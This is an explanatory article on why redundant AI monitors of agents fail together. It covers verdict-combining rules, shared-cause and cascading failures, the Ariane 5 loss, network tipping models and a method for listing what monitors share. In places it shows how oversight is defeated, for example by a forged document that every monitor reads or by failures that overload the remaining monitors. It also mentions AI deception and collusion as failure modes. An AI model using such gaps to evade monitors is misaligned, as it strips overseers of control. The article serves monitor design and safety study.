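# When redundant AI monitors fail together: shared stress, common-cause failure and the trade-off between node and network resilience

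## Why several monitors can miss the same thing

An AI monitor is a model, program or person that checks an AI system's behaviour and flags what looks wrong. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model that acts by itself, running commands, editing files or paying invoices. Some monitors judge an action before it runs and can block it, while others review the record afterwards and alert someone. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) counts language models, rule engines and humans as monitors.

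Large AI companies already use monitors routinely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language-model classifier now checks by default the risky commands that users used to approve by hand. Those users were not strong monitors. They approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test Anthropic ran, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped 143 of these commands. The classifier stopped 937 and would have let the other 116 through. OpenAI monitors all of the tool-using work that its GPT-6 Astra model does for outside customers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this as an extra layer of protection on top of the model's training.

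The usual way to deal with an imperfect safeguard is to add another. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers are adopting this strategy, called defence in depth, to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain it with the "Swiss cheese" picture from accident research, in which every layer has holes and an accident normally gets through only where the holes line up. Several monitors can also check different information. Anthropic's classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch a plan whose individual steps look harmless.

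An ensemble is several monitors that check the same behaviour, together with a rule that combines their verdicts. A miss is one monitor's failure to flag something it should have. A joint failure happens when enough monitors miss the same case for the ensemble to miss it. The combining rule determines how many misses that takes.

### Combining the verdicts

The most cautious rule stops an action if any monitor flags it, so a single monitor can catch a bad action but can also block a good one by mistake. A majority vote is less strict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) defines it for models that judge safety. The ensemble returns "unsafe" if at least half of the judges do, which means at least three out of five.

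Monitors that return a suspicion score instead of a yes or no allow a third rule, which is to average the scores and compare the result with a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, one monitor scores an action at 0.95 and four score it at 0.2. The average is 0.35, so the action goes ahead despite the one high score. Averaging can also be stricter than a majority vote. Two scores of 0.95 and three of 0.3 average 0.56, which stops an action that a majority would have passed.

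Anthropic's classifier reverses the cautious rule by stopping a command only when both of its stages object. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that looks at every command, followed by a slower check that reasons step by step about only the commands the filter flags. The slower check cut false alarms on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on a set of only 52 real dangerous actions.

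### What independence would buy

Take five monitors that each miss 5% of the cases they ought to flag. If any flag stops the action, the ensemble fails only when all five miss:

0.05⁵ = 0.0000003125, or about 3 in 10 million.

Under a majority vote it fails when three, four or five of them miss:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.12%.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which monitors miss. The table also includes false alarms, assuming each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions.

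| Rule | The ensemble misses when | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | it misses | 5% | 1% |
| Any flag stops the action | all five miss | 3 in 10 million | 4.9% |
| Majority vote | three or more miss | 0.12% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every monitor must flag | at least one misses | 22.6% | 1 in 10 billion |

Averaging has no row because the 5% does not settle it; the answer depends on how the scores spread.

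All of the five-monitor figures assume independence, meaning that the chance that a monitor misses a case stays at 5% even if another has already missed it. The common intuition that a bigger panel is better rests on the same assumption. It draws on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, by which a majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added, provided that each is better than chance and votes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

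Dung and Mai calculate the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion times. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. For the five monitors under the any-flag rule, the two extremes are 3 in 10 million and 5%, which is 160,000 times higher.

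Testing each monitor alone cannot narrow that range, because every monitor catches 95% of bad cases at both ends of the range. Watching the ensemble at work is not much better. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that two models agree when they are wrong about the same thing, so the error is not flagged.

### Three ways of failing together

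One shared cause can defeat several monitors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a common-mode failure if the components also fail in the same way. In an example from Zanolini, three strong models check a payment, but all three read the same invoice e-mail, which an attacker has forged. Because they rely on the same document, they protect against the forgery no better than one monitor would. A bad update to a model that every monitor runs on would also cause a common-cause failure, even without an attacker, as would a mistaken instruction pasted into every monitor's prompt.

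Monitors can also miss the same case without any of them breaking, because they have similar weaknesses. Suppose that no monitor ever misses the easiest 90% of cases, and that each monitor independently has a 50% chance of missing each of the rest. Each still misses 5% overall. But all five now miss 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.3% of cases, which is ten thousand times the rate if their misses were independent across all cases. A majority misses 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, so a majority vote of the five misses as many cases as a single monitor. Some guarantees assume a kind of independence that doesn't rule this out. The majority-vote bound in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* assumes that judges err independently "conditional on the item", and the monitors in this example meet that condition.

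Anthropic's test looks like a mild case of the same thing. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, about 5%. That left 110 commands that both missed, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. A person and a classifier share no code, so the most likely explanation is that some commands look more innocent than others.

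Finally, one monitor's failure can spread to others. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, a dangerous command that the fast filter clears never reaches the slower check, even if the slower check would have caught it. A human reviewer can also repeat the monitors' mistake, since someone who sees four clean verdicts before opening a file may well skim it.

Real ensembles can mix these. The two stages of that classifier also run on the same model, and their prompts differ only in the last instruction, so a dangerous command that one stage misses may be the kind the other would miss too.

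### Ariane 5 flight 501

The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight is an unusually clear example of a shared cause. On 4 June 1996 it broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement, which had identical hardware and software. One unit was active and the other ran on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if it detected that the active unit had failed.

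Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had wanted this on the earlier Ariane 4 because it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, and they kept it on Ariane 5 for commonality. The alignment routine calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The value could not get that high on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

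At 36.7 seconds the conversion failed in the standby unit, and its processor shut down, as the specification required after any software exception. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down "for the same reason", so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, began to break up at 39 seconds and triggered its self-destruct system.

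Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and they protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the computer had a workload limit of 80% and they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin. Nobody checked that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. The full flight simulations used software stand-ins for the two units. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test that fed simulated flight signals to the real unit would have exposed the fault.

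The board saw a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" behind all this. A spare protects well against random failure, since two sound units rarely wear out at the same moment, but it does not protect against a design error that both units contain. The board remarked that the shutdown rule had switched off two healthy units. Among other things, it recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of stopping, and that specifications and tests include the trajectory. The European Space Agency (ESA) accepted the recommendations, and its *Ariane 501* (1996) adds a review of how the launcher manages double failures.

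Shared stress is an external condition that every unit faces at once and that makes failure more likely as it worsens. Here it was horizontal velocity. A threshold is the level of stress at which a given unit stops working, and the two units had the same one. The standby failed first and the active unit did not depend on it, so neither failure caused the other. Two units can therefore fail within a twentieth of a second of each other without either affecting the other, and a sudden, simultaneous collapse is not by itself evidence that the units were connected.

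AI monitors from different developers are unlikely to share a limit that exact. Copies of one model running the same prompt might come close.

A stress is also shared only if it affects every monitor. In Anthropic's test, long sessions affected only the human testers, who blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

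### Monitors as a network

Network science offers another way to describe joint failure, using nodes and the links that join them. If each of five monitors is a node, a link runs from monitor A to monitor B when B sees A's verdict before giving its own. Coupling is the influence that A's state has on B's while they operate. If a "looks fine" from A moves B's suspicion score from 0.6 to 0.4, the coupling is considerable. If B ignores A, the coupling is zero, even if a diagram of the system shows a link. The two stages of Anthropic's classifier have a one-way link, and coupling is at its maximum for any command that the filter clears, because the second check never runs. Two monitors that use the same underlying model but never see each other's output have no link. They may share a cause of failure, but drawing a link between them would confuse that with coupling.

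Coupling can also help. If A understands a case that B would have missed alone, A's note may help B catch it. Eom (2017), in *Resilience of networks to environmental stress*, simulated networks in which every node faces the same worsening conditions and neighbours support each other, and found that nodes with short paths to the rest of the network hold out longer and then collapse together. If monitors behaved like that, an ensemble whose members compare notes would look sturdier than any single member through a long period of mild stress, and then all its members would fail at nearly the same point.

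Eom's nodes are equations, though, and it is far from obvious that monitors support one another as those nodes do. Ariane's inertial units failed together with no support passing between them. Does the finding that connected nodes survive longer and then collapse together help predict when AI monitors will fail together, or would a list of what the monitors share predict it just as well?

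## The network model in which nodes survive longer and then collapse together

Most research on how networks fail removes nodes or cuts links and measures how much of the network still holds together. Eom instead left every node and link in place and slowly raised the shared stress. Networks with a few heavily linked hubs are robust when nodes fail at random, but in these simulations they collapsed abruptly when the shared stress rose slightly. Monitors that suddenly have to read much longer transcripts face shared stress rather than the loss of nodes or links.

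### One node under stress

A single number, x, describes the condition of a node. The node is active when x is positive and collapsed when x is negative. Over time x changes at the rate

dx/dt = −a + bx − x³

where a is the shared stress and b is the node's strength, which Eom calls its growth rate. The cubed term only stops x from growing without limit.

The node comes to rest where the right-hand side is zero, which means where a = bx − x³. So the most stress an active node can bear is the largest value that bx − x³ reaches for positive x. Its slope, b − 3x², is zero at x = √(b/3), and its value there is

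b√(b/3) − (b/3)^(3/2) = 3(b/3)^(3/2) − (b/3)^(3/2) = 2(b/3)^(3/2).

This is the node's threshold, which is about 0.38 for b = 1, 1.09 for b = 2 and exactly 2 for b = 3. Above the threshold the node has no positive resting point, so x falls until it reaches the negative one. A node with b = 2 is still at x = 0.82 when it reaches the threshold, then falls to −1.63. Nodes with negative b have no threshold of this kind and simply decline.

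The equation stays the same if the signs of x and a are both reversed, so a collapsed node with b = 2 recovers only once the stress has dropped to −1.09. Negative stress means conditions that favour the node. The need to lower the stress well below the point of collapse before function returns is called hysteresis.

A node between its two thresholds can rest in either state, and a shock can push it from one to the other. At a stress of 0.5, the node with b = 2 rests at 1.27 and recovers from any shock that leaves it above 0.26. At a stress of 1, it rests at 1.00 and must be left above 0.62 to recover. Its resting level falls by only 0.27, but the largest drop it can recover from shrinks from 1.01 to 0.38.

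### What a link does

In the network, each node i follows the same equation with one more term:

dxᵢ/dt = −a + bᵢxᵢ − xᵢ³ + (D/kᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 if they don't, kᵢ is the number of links node i has, and D is the coupling strength. The new term equals D times the difference between the neighbours' average value and the node's own value, so it pulls each node's value towards that average.

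A node's links support it while its neighbours are healthy but drag it down once they have failed. For a node with b = 1 and D = 1, the two linear terms in x cancel, leaving dx/dt = m − a − x³, where m is the neighbours' average. The node is then active whenever the stress is below m. If its neighbours stay at 1, it lasts until the stress reaches 1, although alone it would have failed at 0.38. If they have collapsed to −1, it collapses at any stress above −1.

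Eom calls the support a subsidy of activity. The model is based on work on ecosystems, where the subsidy is literal because organisms spread from a thriving patch to a struggling one.

### From lattice to random network

Eom simulated networks of 10,000 nodes with an average of four links each. The simulations set the coupling strength to 1 and drew each node's b uniformly at random between 0 and 3.

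Eom started with a regular network, in which nodes link only to near neighbours in a repeating pattern. This one was a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join up. A standard procedure then rewires each link to a random node with probability P, which at P = 0.25 moves about 5,000 of the 20,000 links. A disordered network has enough random links that any two nodes are a few steps apart, which network scientists call the small-world property. The average distance between two nodes is 50 steps on the 100-by-100 grid, compared with about seven in a fully random network of the same size and density. Eom also tested two networks that do not start from a grid, one that joins random pairs of nodes and a "scale-free" one, in which a few hubs have very many links.

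Every run began at a stress of −0.8 with all nodes active. The stress rose to 0.8 in steps of 0.01, with time for the network to settle after each step, and then came back down.

Networks with P of 0.1 or less declined gradually. In those with P of 0.25 or more, and in both of the other random networks, the nodes collapsed almost all at once, and the curve was about ten times as steep as the lattice's. But nodes in these disordered networks withstood more stress than those in the lattice before they began to fail. Eom describes this as a trade-off between node resilience (how much stress individual units withstand before they fail) and network resilience (how far the whole network avoids sudden, hard-to-reverse collapse as stress rises).

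All the networks showed hysteresis after the stress rose all the way to 0.8. Reversing the stress earlier, between 0.41 and 0.55, made recovery easier in the lattice, where many nodes were still active and could help others recover. It did not help the disordered networks, because hardly any of their nodes were still active once they had passed the threshold.

Eom also tested two kinds of shock. One lowered x by 0.1 at every node, and the other lowered it by 1.0 at a random tenth of the nodes, so each reduced the network's average x by 0.1. Neither tipped the lattice into a different state at any stress tested, but the disordered networks became more likely to tip as the stress approached their threshold.

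### Are the long links responsible?

Rewiring changes several things about a network, so Eom ran a control, dividing the lattice into four equal parts and rewiring links only inside one of them. The number of rewired links matched the total in the P = 0.25 network, which meant rewiring roughly every link in that quarter. Because none of the new links crossed the network, the average distance between nodes stayed longer than in the P = 0.25 network. The control network declined gradually, apart from a small jump when the rewired quarter collapsed as a block.

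So the number of random links does not cause a network-wide collapse. The jump is probably more informative, since it suggests that nodes collapse together only as far as the shortcuts reach. The control does not completely isolate the effect of distance, though, because three quarters of its nodes still sit in an ordinary lattice, which declines gradually anyway. A stricter control would spread short random links over the whole grid.

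### No links, and every possible link

Two extreme cases can be calculated without a simulation. Eom's paper doesn't include these calculations, but both follow from the equation with D = 1 and b spread evenly between 0 and 3.

Without coupling, each node fails at its own threshold. When the stress reaches a, every node with b below 3(a/2)^(2/3) has collapsed. These nodes are a fraction (a/2)^(2/3) of the total, which is 47% at a = 0.65. The last node fails at a = 2.

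Now link every node to every other. The neighbours' average is then the average of the whole network, X, and each node follows

dx/dt = (X − a) + (b − 1)x − x³.

Write h for X − a, the push that all the nodes receive equally. While h is positive, every node has a positive resting point, even one with b = 0. So nothing collapses as long as the network's average stays above the stress. How long can that last? For any push h, the average of the resting points is

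m(h) = ⅓ [⅔(q³ − p³) + h ln(q/p)]

where p and q are the resting points of the weakest and strongest nodes, given by p³ + p = h and q³ − 2q = h. This average has to equal X, so the stress that goes with a push h is m(h) − h. That comes to 0.629 when h is close to zero, peaks at 0.652 when h is about 0.07, and is back down to 0.628 at h = 0.2. Above a stress of 0.652, then, the nodes cannot all stay active. They cannot stop halfway either, because a partly collapsed network can come to rest only at stresses below 0.63. Once the stress passes 0.652, every node goes.

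| Shared stress a | Collapsed, no links | Collapsed, all linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 22% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 34% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.66 | 48% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 63% | 100% |
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |

Eom's disordered networks collapsed at stresses between 0.4 and 0.6, slightly lower than in the fully linked case. This seems reasonable, since an average over four neighbours is less reliable than one over 10,000 nodes.

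The table shows that connecting the nodes prevents early failures but then makes them all fail together, so only the weaker 47% survive longer than they would alone. The other 53% would have withstood a stress of 0.652 by themselves, but the collapse makes them fail early. The average threshold of the unlinked nodes is 0.8, so in this limit linking every node to every other lowers the stress that the average node withstands. Eom describes nodes in disordered networks as more resilient than nodes in a lattice, which are also coupled, and is referring to the stress at which failures begin.

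Counting active nodes would give no warning of the collapse, because all of them stay active until it happens. Their average activity does fall, from about 1.22 at zero stress to 0.72 just before the collapse.

### The same calculation with five nodes

Real sets of monitors are far smaller than ten thousand nodes. A more realistic example has five nodes, with strengths of 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. Unlinked, they fail one at a time, at stresses of 0.06, 0.33, 0.71, 1.17 and 1.71. When each is linked to the other four with D = 1, all five fail at a stress of about 0.705, calculated by the same method. Whether the links help depends on how many nodes have to work.

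| The group works as long as | It fails at, no links | It fails at, all linked |
|---|---|---|
| at least one node is active | 1.71 | 0.705 |
| at least three are active | 0.707 | 0.705 |
| all five are active | 0.06 | 0.705 |

If a collapsed node stands for a monitor that misses, the first row is the rule that any one flag stops the action, the second is a majority vote, and the third is the rule that every monitor must flag. Linking the nodes cuts tolerance by more than half under the any-flag rule, raises it substantially when every monitor must flag, and barely changes it under a majority vote. The near-tie in the majority row depends on the strengths chosen, but the direction of the change in the other two rows does not depend on the details. The any-flag rule needs only one survivor, so it loses tolerance when the links keep the strongest node from outlasting the rest.

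With five nodes, the contrast between a lattice and a random network also mostly disappears, because even in a ring of five no two nodes are more than two steps apart. If the members of a small ensemble influence each other at all, the strength of the coupling and the similarity of the members matter far more than the shape of the network.

### Conditions for a sudden collapse

Random links are only one way to get a sudden collapse. Eom chose the main settings so that the lattice would decline gradually, to see whether rewiring alone could change that. The paper's appendices vary the settings without rewiring the lattice, and its response becomes abrupt as D rises from 0.8 to 1.8, or as the range of b narrows from 0–5 to 0–1. Going from 4 links per node to 80 has the same effect on a one-dimensional ring. Long-range links therefore matter most when coupling is moderate and the nodes differ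 a good deal. A small increase in D can also make a rewired lattice collapse abruptly. At P = 0.1, the lattice could still rest in a range of partly collapsed states after its threshold when D was 1, but it jumped when D was 1.2.

The result also held when half the nodes had negative b and so would have declined gradually on their own. It held too for a model of vegetation under grazing, which used a different equation and a coupling strength of 0.3. In that model, however, the disordered networks recovered slightly more easily if the stress was reversed early, because a few very strong nodes were still active.

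Eom left out noise, meaning random fluctuations in the nodes, and limits the conclusions to systems with little of it. This seriously restricts how well they apply to anything resembling a language model, whose verdict on the same case can change from one run to the next. Villa Martín, Bonachela and colleagues (2015) had found in *Eluding catastrophic shifts* that ingredients such as noise can turn a catastrophic shift into a smoother one that is easily reversed. Weissmann, Shnerb and Kessler (2017), in *Simulation of Spatial Systems with Demographic Noise*, traced a numerical problem in part of that work to the simulation method, which was biased towards the active state unless the time steps were very small. In one of their tests, the method kept a population alive at a stress where even the noise-free equation has no active state. Their correction concerns where the transition happens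 and doesn't rule out that noise smooths it. They describe the transition in one dimension as always continuous.

The kind of coupling Eom uses seems able to both help and hinder noise-driven jumps from one state to the other, judging by the title of *Diffusive coupling facilitates and impedes noise-induced escape in interacting bistable elements* (2024).

The stress in Eom's runs also rose slowly. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review, distinguishes between tipping caused by a slow change that crosses a threshold, by fluctuations, and by a change too fast for the system to keep up with. Eom's model covers the slow case, but a new attack that reaches every monitor on the same afternoon may be the fast case.

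### Earlier work on the trade-off

Ecologists had described the trade-off before Eom simulated it. Van Nes and Scheffer (2005), in *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, ran three ecological models on a line of patches. When nothing moved between the patches, each one shifted at its own level of stress, and the ecosystem as a whole changed gradually. When organisms moved between patches that differed at random, the response was "surprisingly catastrophic", with almost as much hysteresis as if all the patches had been identical. The response was gradual if the patches instead ran in a smooth gradient from good to bad.

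This result suggests that variety alone may not prevent a joint collapse. The randomly scattered patches were all different, but the links between them cancelled out most of the benefit. The patches also formed a perfectly regular line with no shortcuts, so an ensemble with no unusual connections could still collapse suddenly if the coupling between neighbours is strong enough.

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Anticipating critical transitions*, describe a general "trade-off between local and systemic resilience". Similar, highly connected units resist change because the rest of the system repairs local damage, until they all shift together. They warn that repeated recovery can be misleading. Caribbean coral reefs had repeatedly recovered from storms, and scientists considered them highly resilient, until a sea urchin disease in the 1980s set off a large-scale collapse. Eom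 added the effect of the network's shape. Rewiring alone changed a gradual decline into a sudden one, with the number of links, the coupling strength and the spread of strengths unchanged.

The mechanism is easiest to follow with two units. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2014) uses essentially the same equation and lets one unit, the driver, influence a second, the follower. Its units tip upwards instead of downwards, which makes no difference. With b = 1, the follower alone tips at a stress of 0.385. At a coupling strength of 0.1, a driver on the point of tipping raises the follower's threshold to 0.443. Once the driver has tipped, the threshold drops to 0.269. A follower whose own stress is between those two values tips at the same moment as the driver. This 0.17-wide window grows in proportion to the coupling strength. The driver's effects before and after it tips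 are the support and the drag from Eom's model, here with a single link.

Brummitt and colleagues also found that a shift can skip a unit. In a chain of three, the first unit can change the second just enough to tip the third, even though the second doesn't tip. So a healthy middle unit doesn't guarantee that the trouble has stopped there.

### Later work and what it changes

Later studies mostly changed one ingredient of the model, and in two cases the conclusion changed with it.

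Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks*, replaced the shared stress with a local one. They pushed a single node until it tipped and counted how many others followed. They found the opposite of Eom's pattern. Rewiring made networks of 100 nodes safer, and the most vulnerable networks were those with tight local clusters. In a cluster, a tipped node pushes its neighbour directly and through a third node linked to both. The coupling also differed from Eom's, because an untipped node sits at zero and gives its neighbours no support, so links can only spread failure. The network's shape had a large effect only in sparse networks, and the effect had faded by about 19 links per node.

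The danger of random links therefore depends on the threat. If conditions worsen for all nodes and healthy nodes support weak ones, random links delay failures but make them happen together. If one node fails first and the links only spread failure, tight clusters are more dangerous than random links. The wiring diagram alone does not show which case applies.

Kundu, MacLaren and colleagues (2022), in *Mean-field theory for double-well systems on degree-heterogeneous networks*, kept the shared stress but did not divide the coupling by each node's number of links, as Eom does. With that division, a hub with a hundred neighbours receives no more total influence than a node with four. Without it, well-connected nodes tipped first and the rest followed in stages, both in scale-free networks and in two real social networks. The weak coupling probably contributed, but the result still casts doubt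 on the idea that a network with hubs must collapse at a single point. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022) studies staged transitions like these, including a case in which one stressor acts equally on every node.

An average can also hide such a stage. In an example from *Node-Level Resilience Loss in Dynamic Complex Networks* (Moutsinas and Guo, 2018), after removing one well-chosen link, the network's average still recovered almost exactly as before, but one node never recovered.

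Cascades may also depend on how groups of nodes interact, not just pairs. *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (Ghosh and Shrimali, 2025) added group effects, in which two neighbours that have both tipped push a third harder than they would separately. In random networks with an average of four links per node, pairwise coupling alone needed a strength of about 0.12 to start a cascade. With group effects, a cascade could start at lower strengths, and in a slightly denser network 0.05 was enough to tip nearly every node. When the group effect was repulsive, it suppressed cascades that pairwise links would have caused. The paper's example is a third person whose disagreement weakens a consensus that two others would have reached.

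*Physical Review E* published Eom's paper in April 2018, and the University of Strathclyde's record of it lists 11 citations and no correction. None of the later studies above repeats its simulation with the same coupling and shared stress, so the finding about rewired lattices rests on one author's work. More broadly, the 2026 review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* describes tipping in systems spread over space as perhaps one of the biggest open challenges, partly because spatial structure can turn an abrupt response into a gradual one.

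## Listing what the monitors share and how they influence one another

An assessment starts by listing what the monitors have in common and which monitors influence which. Both shared features and influence can make monitors fail together, but they correspond to different terms in Eom's equation. A condition that every monitor faces is part of the stress, a. Monitors with the same parts have similar strengths, b, so they fail at similar levels of stress. Influence is the coupling, D, which is the only term that can produce the trade-off between node and network resilience.

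### What the monitors have in common

Nuclear risk analysts make a similar list. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "common cause component group" for components with a high potential to fail from the same cause. They are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The equivalents for AI monitors are roughly these:

| Shared item | What to record | A fault that could affect every monitor sharing it |
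|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model and version behind each monitor, and behind the agent | A type of dangerous command that the model does not recognise |
| Training data | The developer, known data sources, and any training on another model's output | The same false belief in models from different developers |
| Prompt | The exact text, and the order in which evidence appears | An instruction that wrongly exempts a folder |
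| Evidence | Every log, document and summary, and where each comes from | A log that leaves out a command |
| Tools | Search, file readers, code execution | A file reader that cuts off long files |
| Hosting | Provider, account and usage limits | An outage |
| Conditions | Transcript length, cases per hour, languages, new kinds of task | Transcripts longer than any in the monitors' tests |

The base-model row includes the agent because a monitor may be more lenient toward models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models make 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. Judges from every family favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This is only weak evidence about monitoring, because the judges were comparing the quality of answers, not looking for dangerous behaviour.

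Using different base models does not guarantee different mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language-model judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Two judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the real results. The paper attributes this to similar expectations the judges learned in training. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible trios of its five best judges. The best trio was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

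The order of the evidence can change a verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), eight judges saw the same two answers in both orders. The weakest judge changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and the strongest judges in 12% to 15%. If every monitor receives the evidence in the same order, that order could push them all towards the same mistake.

Tracing each document back to its source helps fill in the evidence row, because two monitors may read different files that come from the same log.

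### Which faults would defeat which monitors

The inventory shows what could go wrong for several monitors at once. The next step is to check each monitor against each possible fault. Dung and Mai did this for seven alignment techniques, which try to make AI systems behave as intended. We can use their method here, but their findings don't carry over directly because they didn't cover monitoring.

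They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven general conditions that could defeat very different techniques, because these are most likely to defeat several at once. They gave arguments for whether each condition applied to each technique, drawing partly on published work. They ran no experiments and assigned no probabilities to the cells.

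The first two techniques train a model on ratings from people or from another AI. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

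In the table, X means the condition could defeat the technique, a dash means it should not, and a question mark means the answer is unclear.

| Technique | High cost of safety | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Poor generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | X | X | – | X | X | X |
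| AI feedback | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Weak-to-strong | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Debate | ? | X | – | X | X | X | X |
| Representation engineering | – | – | X | – | – | – | X |
| Scientist AI | X | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | X | – | – | – | – | – | X |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training, for example on insecure code. Poor generalisation means that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

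The rows for AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are identical, so adding one to the other gives no extra protection against any condition in the table. Human feedback differs from them only in the collusion column. All three are easy to add to the way companies already train models, which is why they share so many weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair, since the only condition marked X for both is poor generalisation, which could defeat six of the seven techniques.

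Some of these cells are debatable, and the paper's text sometimes contradicts its table. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as safe from both. The text also concludes that capability gains are a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. An assessor should therefore write down the reason for each cell so that others can challenge it.

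The same method works for monitors. Suppose five monitors check a coding agent. A and B run on model X, and B also reads the agent's reasoning. C runs on a different model but has the same prompt as A and B. D is a rule engine. E is a person who reads a summary that model X writes. The system counts a missing verdict as no flag.

| Condition | A | B | C | D | E | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
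| Model X does not recognise a dangerous command | miss | miss | – | – | miss | 3 |
| The shared prompt wrongly exempts a folder | miss | miss | miss | – | – | 3 |
| The log leaves out a command | miss | ? | miss | miss | miss | 4 or 5 |
| Model X's host goes down | miss | miss | – | – | miss | 3 |

Each of these conditions defeats a majority vote because it leaves at most two monitors able to flag the case. If a single flag is enough to stop the action, only the incomplete log can cause a joint failure, and only if the agent's reasoning doesn't reveal the missing command to B. Because of that summary, the person misses the same cases as A in three of the four rows, despite looking like the most independent member of the group. The probability of a joint failure also depends on how often each condition occurs, which the table does not show.

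### Who influences whom

The second part of the inventory is a graph of influence, with an arrow from monitor A to monitor B wherever something A does can change B's verdict. The obvious arrows come from verdicts, scores or explanations that B sees before deciding. Shared memory adds less obvious ones, since A may write a note today that B reads on another case next week. Discussion rounds create arrows in both directions. An arrow also runs from A to B if B takes over A's cases when A stops.

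Each arrow needs a strength as well as a direction. A simple way to estimate the strength is to give B the same cases with and without A's output and count how many of B's verdicts change. It is best to count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, because the total does not show whether A's output makes B more accurate.

The support in Eom's model can delay failure, as a helpful note from A to B might. Passing on work can hasten it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how one overloaded copy of a service can fail and increase the load on the remaining copies, making them more likely to fail too.

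Suppose that five monitors can handle 28, 30, 32, 34 and 36 cases per minute, and that the system divides incoming cases equally between them. If the system does not reassign a stopped monitor's cases, the monitors stop one at a time, as the total passes 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 cases per minute. If the system does reassign them, the first monitor still stops at 140, but the remaining four then receive 35 cases each. That is too many for three of them, and the last one is left with all 140, so all five stop at the total that stopped the first.

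Load transfer therefore produces a sudden collapse like that of Eom's disordered networks, but without first delaying any failures. It can also make recovery difficult. If cases keep arriving at 140 per minute, a monitor that restarts alone receives all of them and stops again.

The same arrow can represent support at one time and added load at another. If A sends its hard cases to B, this helps while B has spare capacity, but it may overload B on a busy day. The graph should therefore record each arrow's effect under both normal and heavy load.

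### Checking whether the trade-off can apply

Once the graph is complete, three checks show whether the network model is worth using. The first is whether the nodes are coupled. If they aren't, D = 0 and the last term of Eom's network equation disappears, so each node follows the equation for a single node. The links appear only in that term, through Aᵢⱼ and kᵢ, so a lattice, a random network and a set of unconnected nodes all respond to stress in the same way. Without support from neighbours, nothing delays a failure, so there is no trade-off between node and network resilience.

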